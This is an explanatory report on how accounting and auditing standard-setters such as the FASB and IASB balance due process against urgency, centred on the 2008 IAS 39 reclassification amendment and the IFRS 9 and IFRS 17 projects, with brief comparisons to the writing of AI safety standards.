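# How accounting and auditing standard-setters handle urgent change, and what this means for AI safety standards

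## Who writes accounting and auditing standards, and why they are slow

Accounting standards set which figures a company must report to its investors and how it must calculate them. Auditing standards govern how outside accountants check those figures. In the United States, the European Union and many other places, specialist boards outside government write both kinds of standard, and public authorities give the rules legal force. A board normally publishes an exposure draft (a proposed standard or amendment, open for public comment), reads the replies, debates them in public and votes. A large revision often takes years. During the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, companies, investors and governments wanted answers within weeks, and the boards found ways to go faster. Their record is useful to anyone writing rules for a subject that changes quickly, including AI safety.

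### The boards and the authorities behind them

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body with seven full-time members, has written accounting standards since 1973. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, the power to set accounting rules for listed companies, but the SEC chooses to recognise the FASB's standards instead of writing its own. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to the Enron scandal, the SEC (2003) renewed that recognition in a policy statement that requires companies to follow FASB standards "unless the Commission directs otherwise." Under the Act, the SEC may recognise only a private body that has procedures for promptly considering necessary changes and whose trustees mostly have no recent ties to audit firms. For the FASB, these are the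 trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, who appoint and oversee its members. Listed companies fund the board through an annual fee, which the SEC says is subject to its review.

The SEC has rarely refused a FASB standard, but it expects the board to give timely guidance on questions the SEC considers of immediate significance to investors, and to tell it promptly when the board cannot settle a matter in an acceptable time. In practice, this lets the SEC decide what counts as urgent. The board also has no enforcement powers. Its then chairman, Robert Herz, told a House subcommittee that a company's officers and directors, its auditors and ultimately the SEC are responsible for compliance (Herz 2009, *Testimony of Robert H. Herz*).

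The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), founded in 2001 and based in London, writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which listed companies use in the EU and in many other countries. The 22 trustees of its parent, the IFRS Foundation, appoint the IASB's members, raise its money and oversee its due process, the published steps that a standard-setter must follow before issuing or changing a standard. A Monitoring Board of public authorities, created in 2009, oversees the trustees. Its members include the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and China's finance ministry, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news service. In August 2026, the trustees named Sam Woods as the IASB's chair from 1 October (IFRS Foundation, 2026), and the Monitoring Board approved Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's securities regulator, as the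 trustees' next chair (IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board, 2026). IASB members sit as individuals and do not represent countries. The constitution provides for 14 members, but the IFRS Foundation (2026) expects to have ten from 2028 because the trustees want an affordable board.

An IASB standard has no legal force of its own. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002), EU listed companies must use international standards in their group accounts, but only those that the European Commission has adopted, a step known as endorsement. The Commission may adopt a standard only if it is compatible with a true and fair view of a company's finances, is "conducive to the European public good" and yields relevant, reliable and comparable information. The EU introduced endorsement, according to EY's *IFRS accounting standards adopted by the European Union* (2026),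 because the Commission thought it wrong to hand standard-setting unconditionally and irrevocably to a private organisation over which it had no influence.

EU endorsement adds further delay. After the IASB issues a standard, an advisory group called EFRAG gives the Commission its opinion, a committee of member-state representatives votes on a draft regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. The IASB issued IFRS 18, on the layout of financial statements, in April 2024. EFRAG gave its advice in May 2025 and the committee voted that September, but the Commission had still not adopted the standard at the end of the year.

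The Commission can also leave out parts of a standard, which is known as a carve-out. In 2004 it adopted IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, without two sets of provisions that it judged unready. It endorsed a revised version of one set a year later. The other set concerned hedge accounting, which lets a company report a risk together with the contract that offsets it. EU banks were still using their own adaptation of those rules in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EFRAG launches consultation on amendments to IFRS standards* (2026). When the Commission adopted the insurance standard IFRS 17 in 2021, it let insurers ignore one grouping requirement for certain contracts that make up more than 70% of the EU's life insurance liabilities. Insurers that use the exemption may not claim full compliance with the IASB's standards. The power matters even when the Commission does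 not use it. In October 2008 the IASB amended its rules without consultation while European governments were pressing for another carve-out.

Auditing has a parallel set of institutions, which public authorities in the United States control more closely than they do those for accounting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards for listed companies and inspects the firms that apply them. The FASB's standards apply unless the SEC objects, but the PCAOB's need SEC approval. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported one such approval in November 2026, for the board's rules on quality control inside audit firms, six weeks before they were due to take effect.

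The SEC also has power over the PCAOB's members and budget. It can dismiss members at will, a power the Supreme Court confirmed in 2010. Thomson Reuters quoted Daniel Goelzer, a former member, as saying that it has since become customary to replace the board when political control of the SEC changes, which makes it harder to see the members as purely technical experts. The PCAOB must also send its budget to the SEC, and its 2026 budget was $362.1 million, a cut of 9% (PCAOB, 2025). According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), the board had by then survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it.

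The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international auditing standards, which each country decides whether to adopt. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB) nominates the IAASB's members, checks that it follows due process and approves its standards. The PIOB answers to a Monitoring Group of regulators, which includes the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the European Commission (IOSCO, *Monitoring Group Approves Term Extensions For PIOB Board Members*, 2026). The PIOB has struggled to find funding from outside the audit profession. The profession's global federation supplied about 64% of the PIOB's contributions in 2022 and 26% in 2024 (European Commission, *Activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024*, 2026). No other funder filled the gap, so the six largest accounting networks covered it in 2024 with a one-off €500,000.

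### One bond, several answers

The fiercest disputes over speed have concerned banks, and they involve three concepts. Fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Amortised cost is the amount first paid for the asset, adjusted for repayments, interest and recognised credit losses but not for changes in market prices. Regulatory capital is the funding a bank must have by law to absorb losses, and supervisors calculate it largely from the bank's accounts.

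Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, including a bond it bought for 100, and owes 920 to depositors and other lenders, which leaves shareholders' equity of 80. Its supervisor requires regulatory capital of at least 60. The bond's market price then falls to 70, though the borrower is still paying and the bank expects to collect every payment. Leaving tax aside, the outcome depends on how the bank classifies the bond.

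| Treatment of the bond | Bond in the accounts | Loss in reported profit | Equity | Regulatory capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Fair value, held for trading | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Fair value, available for sale | 70 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Fair value, available for sale, supervisor disregards the loss | 70 | 0 | 50 | 80 |

"Available for sale" is a category for securities that a bank may sell but does not actively trade. Changes in their price are recorded directly in equity, not in profit. The last row shows a prudential filter, a supervisor's adjustment that removes certain accounting gains or losses from regulatory capital. Where capital drops to 50, the bank is 10 short of the minimum and has to raise money, cut its dividend or sell assets. Amortised cost leaves out changes in market price but still includes expected losses. If the bank came to expect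 that the borrower would default on 10 of the debt, the bond would be valued at 90 and equity would be 70.

In 2008 critics of fair value argued that it fed a spiral in which falling prices forced write-downs, write-downs reduced capital, and banks short of capital sold assets, which pushed prices lower still. Herz answered that many banks held most of their assets as loans at amortised cost, that the definition of fair value excludes distressed sales, and that bank supervisors could adjust the capital figures themselves. He cited an SEC study of 22 failed banks, which found that most had used fair value only in limited circumstances. The critics had a point about securities that had stopped trading, for which no reliable price existed. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, acknowledged this to Congress in February 2009 but opposed suspending the rules.

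Later research mostly supports Herz. Jannis Bischof, Christian Laux and Christian Leuz summarised it in *What the financial crisis teaches us about bank disclosure and loss recognition* (SAFE Finance Blog, 2022) and found no good evidence that fair value accounting had caused or worsened the crisis. Two banks that got into trouble early, Germany's IKB and Britain's Northern Rock, reported almost everything at amortised cost. Late recognition of loan losses did more harm, which they blamed on managers' reluctance and weak enforcement more than on the accounting rules. They also found that in countries with prudential filters, banks with fair value losses were less inclined to take early corrective steps such as raising equity or cutting dividends. Relief that helps calm a crisis can therefore weaken banks' incentives to take steps that might have prevented it.

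### Reasons for going slowly

Much of the delay is deliberate. Board members do not run banks or insurance companies, and a rule that looks sound may produce nonsense when someone applies it to an unusual contract. Consultation lets the people who will use the rule find such problems before it takes effect. The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) gives this as a reason for consulting, along with learning what alternatives exist and what effects a change is likely to have. But consultation catches only the problems that somebody can foresee. The FASB issued its fair value measurement standard, Statement 157, in September 2006, and companies began to apply it after November 2007. By the autumn of 2008, some were complaining that it gave too little guidance on valuing an asset whose market had become inactive.

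Standard-setters are also slow because they need to be fair to groups with different interests. Investors generally want current prices, bank supervisors care about stability, and companies have to pay to produce the figures. Board members are not elected, so their legitimacy depends heavily on hearing from these groups and explaining their decisions.

A fixed procedure also helps a board withstand pressure. The bank in the example could avoid raising 10 of new capital if the accounting rule changed. Herz compared an accounting standard to a yardstick and warned Congress that "bending the yardstick to favor a particular outcome" would in the long run harm investors and the economy. Consultation also gives lobbyists a way to influence the board, but it makes them argue on the record, where opponents can answer.

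Stable rules also have value. Investors find it difficult to compare one year's accounts with the last if the method has changed, and companies must rebuild systems and retrain staff after each revision.

However, an inadequate rule continues to do harm while the board deliberates. The law recognises this harm. Sarbanes-Oxley requires prompt consideration of changes, and in 2003 the SEC told the FASB to finish projects sooner while still meeting the requirements for public comment. The trade-off is hard to measure, but suppose that the old rule does 2 units of harm each month, and that another month of consultation lowers the chance of a serious mistake by five percentage points. The extra month is worthwhile only if such a mistake would do more than 40 units of harm. That harm depends on how long the mistake would stay in force, so a hasty rule is riskier for a board that revises its rules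 slowly. An expiry date, on which a rule lapses unless the board renews it, limits the harm.

AI safety raises the same question because AI models change while the rule-makers deliberate. AI safety work relies heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, and on safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. A test that takes years to agree on may be useless for the newest models, while a hurried one may miss the danger and give false comfort. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, called financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance" in *Financial Assurance* (2024), and collected proposals for an AI counterpart to the PCAOB and for yearly audits of companies' controls over AI risk. The comparison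 is weakest on authority, because the FASB can be independent of the companies it regulates when the SEC backs it, whereas a developer that writes its own safety framework is also the company that has to follow it.

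## The ordinary procedure and how long it takes

Ordinarily, the IASB takes a proposal through a fixed sequence of steps, which the IFRS Foundation last revised in its *Due Process Handbook* of April 2026. Some steps are mandatory, and others are "comply or explain", which means the board may skip them if it explains why to the Due Process Oversight Committee, a group of trustees that oversees procedure but has no say over the accounting.

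| Step | Status | Normal minimum time for comment |
|---|---|---|
| Research into the problem | Normal practice | 60 days for most requests for information |
| Public vote to start a project | Mandatory | |
| Discussion paper, for major projects | Comply or explain | 120 days |
| Consultative group, public hearings, fieldwork | Comply or explain | |
| Exposure draft | Mandatory | 120 days |
| Public debate of the comments | Mandatory | |
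| Decision on whether to publish a second draft | Mandatory | 90 days if the board publishes one |
| Supermajority ballot | Mandatory | |
| Post-implementation review | Mandatory for new standards and major amendments | 120 days |

### From a problem to a draft

The board's staff first collect evidence, sometimes with help from academics or national standard-setters, on whether companies' reports have a real shortcoming and how it might be fixed. For a project to go further, the board must vote in public to add it to its work plan. This requires a simple majority of those present, with at least 60% of members attending, and they must conclude that the benefits will outweigh the costs. The board consults the public on the whole work plan at least every five years. Before taking on a major project that the last consultation did not cover, it consults its Advisory Council and a forum of national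 standard-setters.

There is one faster way onto the agenda. If every member of the Monitoring Board agrees that a matter is urgent, they can refer it to the IASB, which has to report how it is responding, usually within 30 days. The IASB can still decline the matter if it gives reasons, and a referral does not shorten any of the later steps.

For a major project, the next document is normally a discussion paper, which lays out the problem, the possible solutions and the board's preliminary views. The board can skip this step if it already understands the problem well enough, for instance from an earlier request for information. It can also skip fieldwork, in which companies may test the proposed rules on their actual contracts.

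The board must always publish an exposure draft, which contains the full proposed text, the board's reasoning and the objections of any member who voted against it. If a matter is both narrow and urgent, the board may cut the comment period to as little as 30 days with the oversight committee's consent. Only a vote of 75% of the trustees can allow a shorter period. The board bundles small corrections and clarifications into packages, which have a 90-day comment period. A package may not introduce or change a principle. Under the Handbook's rough test, an item is probably too big for a package if the board needs several meetings to settle it.

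Anyone can read the replies on the Foundation's website. The board is supposed to weigh their arguments and evidence, not simply count them, partly because investors tend to send fewer replies than other groups do. It therefore has to seek investors out through surveys and meetings, and tell the oversight committee how it did so.

### From comments to a rule in force

After the comment period, the board debates the replies in public. Staff normally circulate their papers at least ten days before each meeting. Members may also discuss technical matters privately, but only in groups too small to block a standard, which means at most five people for a board of 14.

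The board must then decide whether the text has changed enough to need a second round of public comment. It considers whether it has made fundamental changes on which people had no chance to comment, and whether a second round would be likely to produce new information. It has discretion to weigh the delay against the benefit of consulting again, and to consult a few affected groups instead of publishing a full second draft.

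Issuing a standard takes nine votes on a board of 14 and eight on any smaller one, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Because the threshold stays at eight as the board shrinks, fewer members are needed to block a standard. It takes six on a board of 13, but three would be enough on the ten-member board that the IFRS Foundation expects to have from 2028, unless the trustees lower the threshold.

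The minimum comment periods total 210 days for a first draft (120) and a second (90), or 330 days if there is also a discussion paper. These totals leave out the research, drafting, debate and voting, as well as the wait before the standard takes effect. The Handbook sets no fixed length for that wait, which has to be long enough for countries to put the rule into law and for companies to prepare. Russell Golden, then the FASB's chairman, estimated the wait at one to two years for some of the large projects his own board was considering, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

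The last step is the post-implementation review, in which the board checks whether a standard works as intended. It asks whether the benefits to investors are significantly lower, or the costs significantly higher, than it expected when it issued the standard. The board publishes a request for information, considers the replies and decides whether to act. It can fix a problem it already knows about without waiting for the review.

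The board normally begins the review within five years of the effective date, and it must explain any longer delay to the oversight committee. Under the 2020 edition of the Handbook, a review normally began sooner, after two years of international use, which was generally 30 to 36 months after the effective date. The trustees now want the board to wait until it has enough information to judge the effects, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026). The trustees took 16 months to get from a draft of these amendments to the final version, although they did not consider the changes fundamental. They published the draft in December 2024, allowed 100 days for comment and received 39 letters. The main purpose was to add the International Sustainability Standards Board, the IASB's sister board, which had been following the same steps since 2022 without being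 mentioned in the Handbook.

### The FASB's lighter version

The FASB goes through similar stages with fewer fixed minimums. Under its *Rules of Procedure* (2011), a comprehensive change to a major topic generally gets at least 60 days for comment, half the IASB's minimum, and a narrower change gets at least 25. The period can be shorter for minor corrections, but the board must consult its trustees before going below 15 days. A discussion paper is optional. Issuing a change takes four of seven votes.

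The chairman used to choose the board's projects after consulting colleagues. The trustees ended that in February 2013, according to IAS Plus' *FAF approves change to FASB/GASB agenda-setting process and reappointment of Marc Siegel* (2013), and members now choose projects by majority vote at a public meeting.

The FASB also reviews its standards and begins monitoring them as soon as it issues them, but it can take years to reach conclusions. In 2016 it issued its leases standard, which made companies put the aircraft, warehouses and other assets they rent on their balance sheets. It reported on the results in November 2025, after companies had already paid the initial costs. It found that the standard had achieved its overall aim, but that both the initial and the continuing costs were "significantly higher than the FASB expected at issuance" (Bramwell (2025), in *FASB Says Certain Costs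 of Leases Standard Were Significantly Higher Than Expected*).

### IAS 39 in pieces

The financial instruments standard, IAS 39, was notoriously complicated. John Smith, an IASB member, counted 12 ways of measuring an instrument under it. In March 2008 the IASB published a discussion paper on simplifying the rules. By spring 2009 it planned to publish a single exposure draft in October and finish the replacement in the first half of 2010.

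European governments found this too slow. The trade magazine The Accountant reported that Charlie McCreevy, the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted solutions in time for companies' 2009 accounts and told a conference that many finance ministers complained of an "over-academic approach to standard-setting". Smith promised urgency but defended due process, saying companies would probably use the new rules for ten years, as they had the old ones. He would not give a completion date, because comments on earlier drafts had sometimes made the board reconsider. Later that month the board split the project into parts so it could finish the most urgent one first.

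| Part of IFRS 9 | Drafts for comment | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which assets to measure at fair value and which at amortised cost | July 2009 | November 2009 |
| Financial liabilities | May 2010 | October 2010 |
| Hedge accounting | December 2010 | November 2013 |
| Recognition of loan losses | November 2009, January 2011, March 2013 | July 2014 |

The first part took four months from draft to standard, with two months for comment. Companies could use it for their 2009 accounts, as the ministers had asked, but those in the EU could not, because the European Commission wanted more time to consider the new rules. The Commission did not endorse IFRS 9 until November 2016, by which time the whole standard was available. The IASB meanwhile postponed the mandatory date from 2013 to 2015 and finally to January 2018. It also reopened the first part. In November 2012 it proposed a further category,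 for bonds that a bank holds both to collect payments and to sell, and it added this category in July 2014. The category works much like "available for sale" in the earlier example.

Splitting the project produced a usable rule within months, but the part on loan losses came last, even though late recognition of those losses had done the greater harm in the crisis. The IASB needed three rounds of consultation on that part, including a joint attempt with the FASB that ended with the two boards adopting different models. Political pressure had focused on fair value, and it influenced the order in which the board finished the parts more than the harm each problem had caused. The board asked the public how the loss rules were working in May 2023, almost nine years after issuing them.

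### A stopgap that lasted 18 years

Insurance took longer still, with the IASB's predecessor beginning a project in 1997 because insurers in different countries measured their obligations in ways that investors could not compare. These obligations are hard to measure because an insurer collects premiums now for claims that may arrive decades later, and small changes in interest rates or expected lifespans greatly alter the figure.

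EU companies were due to switch to international standards in 2005, so the IASB issued a stopgap standard on insurance contracts, IFRS 4, in March 2004. It let insurers keep most of their existing national methods while the board worked on a replacement. The board published a discussion paper in May 2007, an exposure draft in July 2010 and a second one in June 2013. The FASB had been working alongside the IASB, but in 2014 it chose to make limited improvements to its own rules instead. The IASB issued IFRS 17 in May 2017, amended it in June 2020 after insurers and others raised problems with applying it, and moved the mandatory date from 2021 to January 2023.

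IFRS 4 had no expiry date, and it stayed in force for 18 years. Insurers could tolerate it because it required little of them, while the investors who needed comparable figures had no way to get it replaced sooner. If the board waits the full five years before starting its review of IFRS 17, the review will begin in 2028, nearly 11 years after the board issued the standard.

### What lengthens a project

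The dates below start from the first public step, or from when a board took up the problem. The projects are not a representative sample, because the well-known ones are the large ones.

| Project | Start | Rules issued | Mandatory use | Start to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB, which contracts count as derivatives | 2021 | 2025 | After 15 December 2026 | About 5 years |
| IASB, IFRS 9 | March 2008 | July 2014 | January 2018 | Almost 10 years |
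| Both boards, revenue | January 2002 | May 2014 | December 2017 or January 2018 | 16 years |
| IASB, IFRS 17 | May 2007 (discussion paper) | May 2017 | January 2023 | Over 15 years |

Even the small project in the first row took about five years to reach every company. It arose from complaints that the old definition was hard to apply, according to WICPA's *FASB sets clock for derivatives rules update* (2025).

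Comment periods explain little of this. The IASB's three consultations on IFRS 17 were open for about 14 months in total, roughly an eighth of the ten years between the discussion paper and the standard. Consultation also takes up time after the comment period closes, because the board has to respond to the comments and sometimes has to start again. The revenue project, for example, began with a 60-day consultation that drew 32 letters, according to BNN's *FASB Votes to Move Forward with Final Standard on Revenue Recognition*, and went on to a discussion paper and two exposure drafts. The boards missed a late-2011 deadline because of feedback, according to the FASB, whose chairman then hoped to finish in the first half of 2012 (Accountancy Age's *US standard setters 'move slowly to maximise success'*). The standard came out two years later than he had hoped. Companies then said they needed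 more time to prepare, and both boards delayed the effective date by a year.

The voting rule may also affect how long the procedure takes. Rolleri (2016), in *An Evaluation of the Standard Setting Performance of the FASB*, combined performance measures into three factors, which she labelled thoroughness, timeliness and consensus. When the FASB moved from a supermajority to a simple majority, timeliness improved, while thoroughness and consensus declined. When its funding changed from voluntary contributions to mandatory fees, timeliness got worse and the other two did not change significantly.

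These are associations, and they are hard to separate because several changes happened at about the same time. The FASB started with a 5–2 voting requirement, which its trustees lowered to 4–3 in 1977 because they thought it too high a hurdle, and they changed the rule twice more after that (SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*). The last change, back to 4–3, came in 2002. That year Congress also passed Sarbanes-Oxley, which introduced the mandatory fees, and the board began trying to align its standards with the IASB's. All of these changes could have affected a project from 2004. Still, the voting result is in the expected direction, because a board that needs fewer votes can stop negotiating sooner. If it carries over to the IASB, a ten-member board that needs eight votes should agree on more and finish later.

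The figures also understate how long investors wait, because boards usually act on problems that are already widespread. *How does the FASB make decisions?* (Jiang, Wang and Wangerin, 2018) covers 211 standards that the FASB issued between 1973 and 2014. The board's most frequent reason for taking on a project was to reduce inconsistent practice and guidance, so companies had often been reporting the same thing in different ways for some time before it started work. The SEC, the accounting profession's national body and the large audit firms most often raised the issues. They learn of problems from the accounts and questions that reach them, so a new kind of transaction has to become fairly common before they notice it.

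One way to speed up standard-setting is to attempt less at a time. Munter (2023), then the SEC's chief accountant, urged the FASB to give each project a clear and achievable scope and to finish it before changes in markets or the economy overtook it. The experience of IFRS 9, which was split into parts, supports him on speed. But the parts still had to fit together at the end, and nobody in Europe could use any of them until they did.

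Urgent projects also delay the others, because the same few members and staff work on both. The FASB began work on a conceptual framework, a statement of the basic ideas behind its standards, soon after its creation in 1973 and had still not finished it five decades later. Bloomberg Law blamed interruptions from the aftermath of Enron, and later from the financial crisis and the failed effort to merge US and international rules.

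## Consultation skipped: the IASB in October 2008

In October 2008 the IASB changed its financial instruments standard, IAS 39, without public consultation, nine days after European leaders called for the change. The amendment let banks move bonds and loans out of the fair value categories, so that further falls in market prices would no longer reduce their reported profits or, in many cases, their regulatory capital. The change became EU law two days later.

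### From Paris to Brussels in eleven days

The demand arose from a difference between IAS 39 and US rules. Under IAS 39, a bond that a bank had put in its trading category stayed there, at fair value, until the bank sold it. US rules let a bank move a security out of trading in rare situations, and reclassify a loan it had meant to sell if it now intended to keep it for the foreseeable future. After the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and prices collapsed, some in Europe argued that the difference put European banks at a disadvantage.

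On 4 October, the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom met in Paris. According to IAS Plus' *19-point plan emerges from EU G8 heads of state summit* (2008), they wanted European banks to have the same rules by the end of the month for moving assets out of their trading books, including assets the banks already held. On 7 October, the finance ministers of all the EU member states repeated the deadline in the Ecofin Council's *Immediate responses to financial turmoil* (2008) and added that the change should apply from the third quarter. That quarter had ended a week earlier, so the rule would have to be backdated.

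On Wednesday 8 October, McCreevy, the internal market commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission was urgently preparing its own change to the EU's accounting rules. In the speech, *Lamfalussy follow up* (2008), he also said he hoped national supervisors would let banks use the new freedom in their third-quarter results before it became law. The Commission could delete words from an IASB standard but not add any, so he was in effect threatening another carve-out.

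The trustees of the IASC Foundation, as the IFRS Foundation was then called, met in Beijing on Thursday 9 October. David Tweedie, then the IASB's chairman, told them he planned a very fast project, possibly with a one-week comment period, according to one observer's notes, IAS Plus' *Meeting of the IASC Foundation Trustees* (2008). Several trustees were worried by reports that some in Europe wanted the Commission or the Parliament to relax fair value greatly or suspend it. The trustees agreed unanimously that the board could suspend its due process, four days before the board debated a text. The foundation's announcement, *Trustees support IASB's accelerated steps on the credit crisis* (2008), also warned that any weakening of the board's independence would undermine investor confidence.

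The board met in London on Monday 13 October. According to IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, most of the debate concerned impairment, the write-down a bank must record when it has evidence that it will not collect everything it is owed. US impairment rules were tougher on reclassified assets, and one member said this was why American banks seldom reclassified any. The staff's draft included guidance based on the US rules, but members concluded that the two sets of rules were too different to reconcile quickly. Tweedie said the immediate issue was political, and suggested that a joint working group with the FASB could deal with impairment later. In three votes, each 11–2, the board decided to drop the guidance, make the change effective from 1 July and publish it without consultation.

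James Leisenring and John Smith dissented. In the IASB's *Dissenting opinions*, they objected to changing a standard "without any due process". They also argued that the change did not achieve its stated aim, because European banks would get the same freedom to move assets as American banks but not be subject to the American impairment rules. They would have supported a version that included both the freedom and the rules.

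The EU then skipped consultation too. On 14 October, the Commission's advisory group, EFRAG, recommended endorsement. Its supervisory board had allowed it to do so without asking the public, according to EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*. The next day, the member states' representatives voted unanimously in favour and the Commission adopted the change. McCreevy said the Commission had responded in "record time", Mondo Visione's *European Commission Adopts Changes To Mitigate Consequences Of Financial Turmoil* (2008) reported. EFRAG might ordinarily catch a problem that the IASB's consultation had missed, but that week the same political pressure removed both consultations.

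Liz Murrall of the Investment Management Association, a trade body for British fund managers, watched the IASB's meeting and later told a parliamentary committee that members had discussed an eight-day comment period. It would have closed on 21 October, ten days before the ministers' deadline. EU endorsement took only two days, so the consultation could have fitted within the ministers' timetable, but the Commission was moving faster than the ministers had asked.

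In *Reclassification of Financial Assets* (2008), the IASB formally explained that it skipped consultation because the requests were urgent and the change only relaxed existing requirements, to give some companies short-term relief. This makes sense from the banks' point of view, since a relaxation imposes no new work on them, but investors lost information and had no chance to comment.

### Which assets could move

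The text of the amendment, the IASB's *Reclassification of Financial Assets*, created three new kinds of transfer, with different effects on a bank's accounts.

| Transfer | Condition | What later price falls no longer reduce |
|---|---|---|
| From trading to amortised cost | Rare circumstances, or a loan the bank intends and is able to keep | Profit and equity |
| From trading to available for sale | Rare circumstances | Profit |
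| From available for sale to amortised cost | A loan the bank intends and is able to keep | Equity |

Derivatives had to stay at fair value, as did any asset a bank had chosen at acquisition to carry at fair value. The amendment did not define "rare circumstances". The board decided not to mention the crisis in the standard, but stated separately that the market collapse of the third quarter was a possible example of such circumstances.

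A bank had to transfer an asset at its fair value on the date of the transfer, and that value became its new cost. The bank could not reverse losses it had already reported. If it moved the asset to amortised cost, later price falls affected the accounts only if there was also evidence of impairment, such as a default. Under IAS 39, the write-down then covered losses that had already occurred, not expected ones. The transfer date therefore largely determined the asset's later value in the accounts.

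The board required extensive disclosure in exchange for this freedom. As long as a bank kept a transferred asset, the notes to its accounts had to show the asset's value in the accounts, its fair value, and the gain or loss the bank would have reported without the transfer. A careful reader could use these figures to work out what the accounts would have looked like if the bank had not transferred the asset.

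### Choosing the date afterwards

Under the transition rule, a bank that decided on a transfer before 1 November could backdate it as far as 1 July. Most banks had not yet published their third-quarter results, and by mid-October they knew every price since the summer.

Suppose a bank's equity and regulatory capital are both 80 on 1 July, and it must hold capital of at least 60. It has two bonds in its trading category, each worth 95. Bond A rises to 97 by 15 July and then falls to 70 by 30 September, while bond B climbs steadily to 99. The table leaves out tax, interest and the rest of the bank's business, and assumes no impairment.

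| Decision | Bond A on 30 September | Bond B on 30 September | Third-quarter result | Capital on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both bonds in trading | 70 | 99 | Loss of 21 | 59 |
| Move both to amortised cost on 1 July, without knowing later prices | 95 | 95 | 0 | 80 |
| Decide in October to move only bond A, backdated to 15 July | 97 | 99 | Profit of 6 | 86 |

The two bonds would sell for 169 on 30 September whatever the bank decides. If it leaves both as they are, it falls 1 short of its minimum capital. If it decides in October, it can reclassify bond A from the day it was worth most, which avoids the later fall, and keep the gain on bond B. It then reports a profit and exceeds its minimum capital by 26.

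To meet the ministers' demand for third-quarter relief, the board had to allow some backdating, but it did not have to let banks choose the date and the asset. Making 1 July the only permitted date would have helped little, because a bank that moved only bond A would still have reported a profit of 4. To remove most of the advantage, the board would also have had to make banks move all similar assets or none.

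At the board's meeting on 13 October, one member proposed an extra disclosure to reveal transfers that banks had made with hindsight, but staff and some other members thought the planned disclosures already covered this. Members therefore relied on readers to detect the effect of hindsight from the notes.

They had missed a fault in the wording. The original text ended backdating for transfers made "in periods beginning on or after 1 November 2008". Under a literal reading, a company whose quarter began on 1 October could wait until late December and still backdate a transfer to July, choosing from six months of prices. Requests for clarification arrived quickly. According to IASB (2008), the board clarified at the same October meeting that any transfer made on or after 1 November would take effect on the day the company made it, and that no transfer could take effect before 1 July.

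The formal correction followed on 27 November, as IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008) reported. All 13 members approved it, including both earlier dissenters. The correction left the July to October window open. The EU had adopted the relief in two days, but the correction did not appear in the Official Journal of the European Union (2009) until 10 September 2009. Outsiders found the fault so soon that even an eight-day consultation would probably have revealed it. A consultation would have been less likely to remove the hindsight problem, which the board had discussed and accepted.

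The 1 November cut-off caused a different problem in countries where the change first had to pass through local law. The staff asked whether companies there should be able to backdate transfers once their governments had approved the rule. The board refused and expected them to decide before 1 November, subject to local law. Companies could therefore benefit fully from the rule only where governments could act within about two weeks.

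### What banks did with the option

*Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2017) provides the most thorough evidence. It covers 302 international banks, about 40% of which reclassified at least some assets. More than a third of those gained no regulatory capital from it, so roughly 80 banks at most benefited. The total gain was about €19.1 billion at the end of 2008. The published version, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, compares this with the other ways the same banks raised or preserved capital.

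| Measure | Effect on regulatory capital, € billion |
|---|---|
| Government support | 107.8 |
| Lower provisions for loan losses | 35.8 |
| Share issues and other market transactions | 29.7 |
| Recognising expected future tax savings as assets | 23.7 |
| Moving assets out of fair value categories | 19.1 |
| Selling assets | 3.6 |

The transfers provided about 9% of the total. If fair value losses had been the main threat to banks' capital, relief from them should have provided more. This comparison is limited because banks could not use the transfers to undo losses from before July 2008, when prices of some mortgage securities had already been falling for a year.

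Bischof and colleagues also tested why banks used the option. Banks with the least spare capital were the most likely to transfer assets, but such banks may also have wanted to report higher profits. To separate the two motives, the researchers compared countries with different prudential filters. In some countries, supervisors already disregarded losses on available-for-sale assets when calculating banks' capital, so moving those assets to amortised cost could not add to capital, though it had the same effect on the accounts as elsewhere. Banks in those countries were significantly less likely to move them, which is good evidence that capital was a motive. It cannot have been the only one, because many banks transferred assets without gaining any capital. Bischof and colleagues think these banks most likely wanted to protect their reported profits.

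Banks' share prices fell by about 1%, relative to what market movements would predict, when the IASB announced the rule and again when individual banks announced that they had used it, unless news of a guarantee or bailout came at the same time. The first result is weak, because governments were announcing bank rescues in the same days. The second is stronger, because banks' announcements were spread from October 2008 to June 2009 and the researchers could compare them with the results announcements of banks that had not transferred assets. In the 2017 version, the fall disappeared for the banks whose capital ratios gained most. Investors seem to have taken a transfer as a sign that managers expected further losses, which mattered less when the relief was large.

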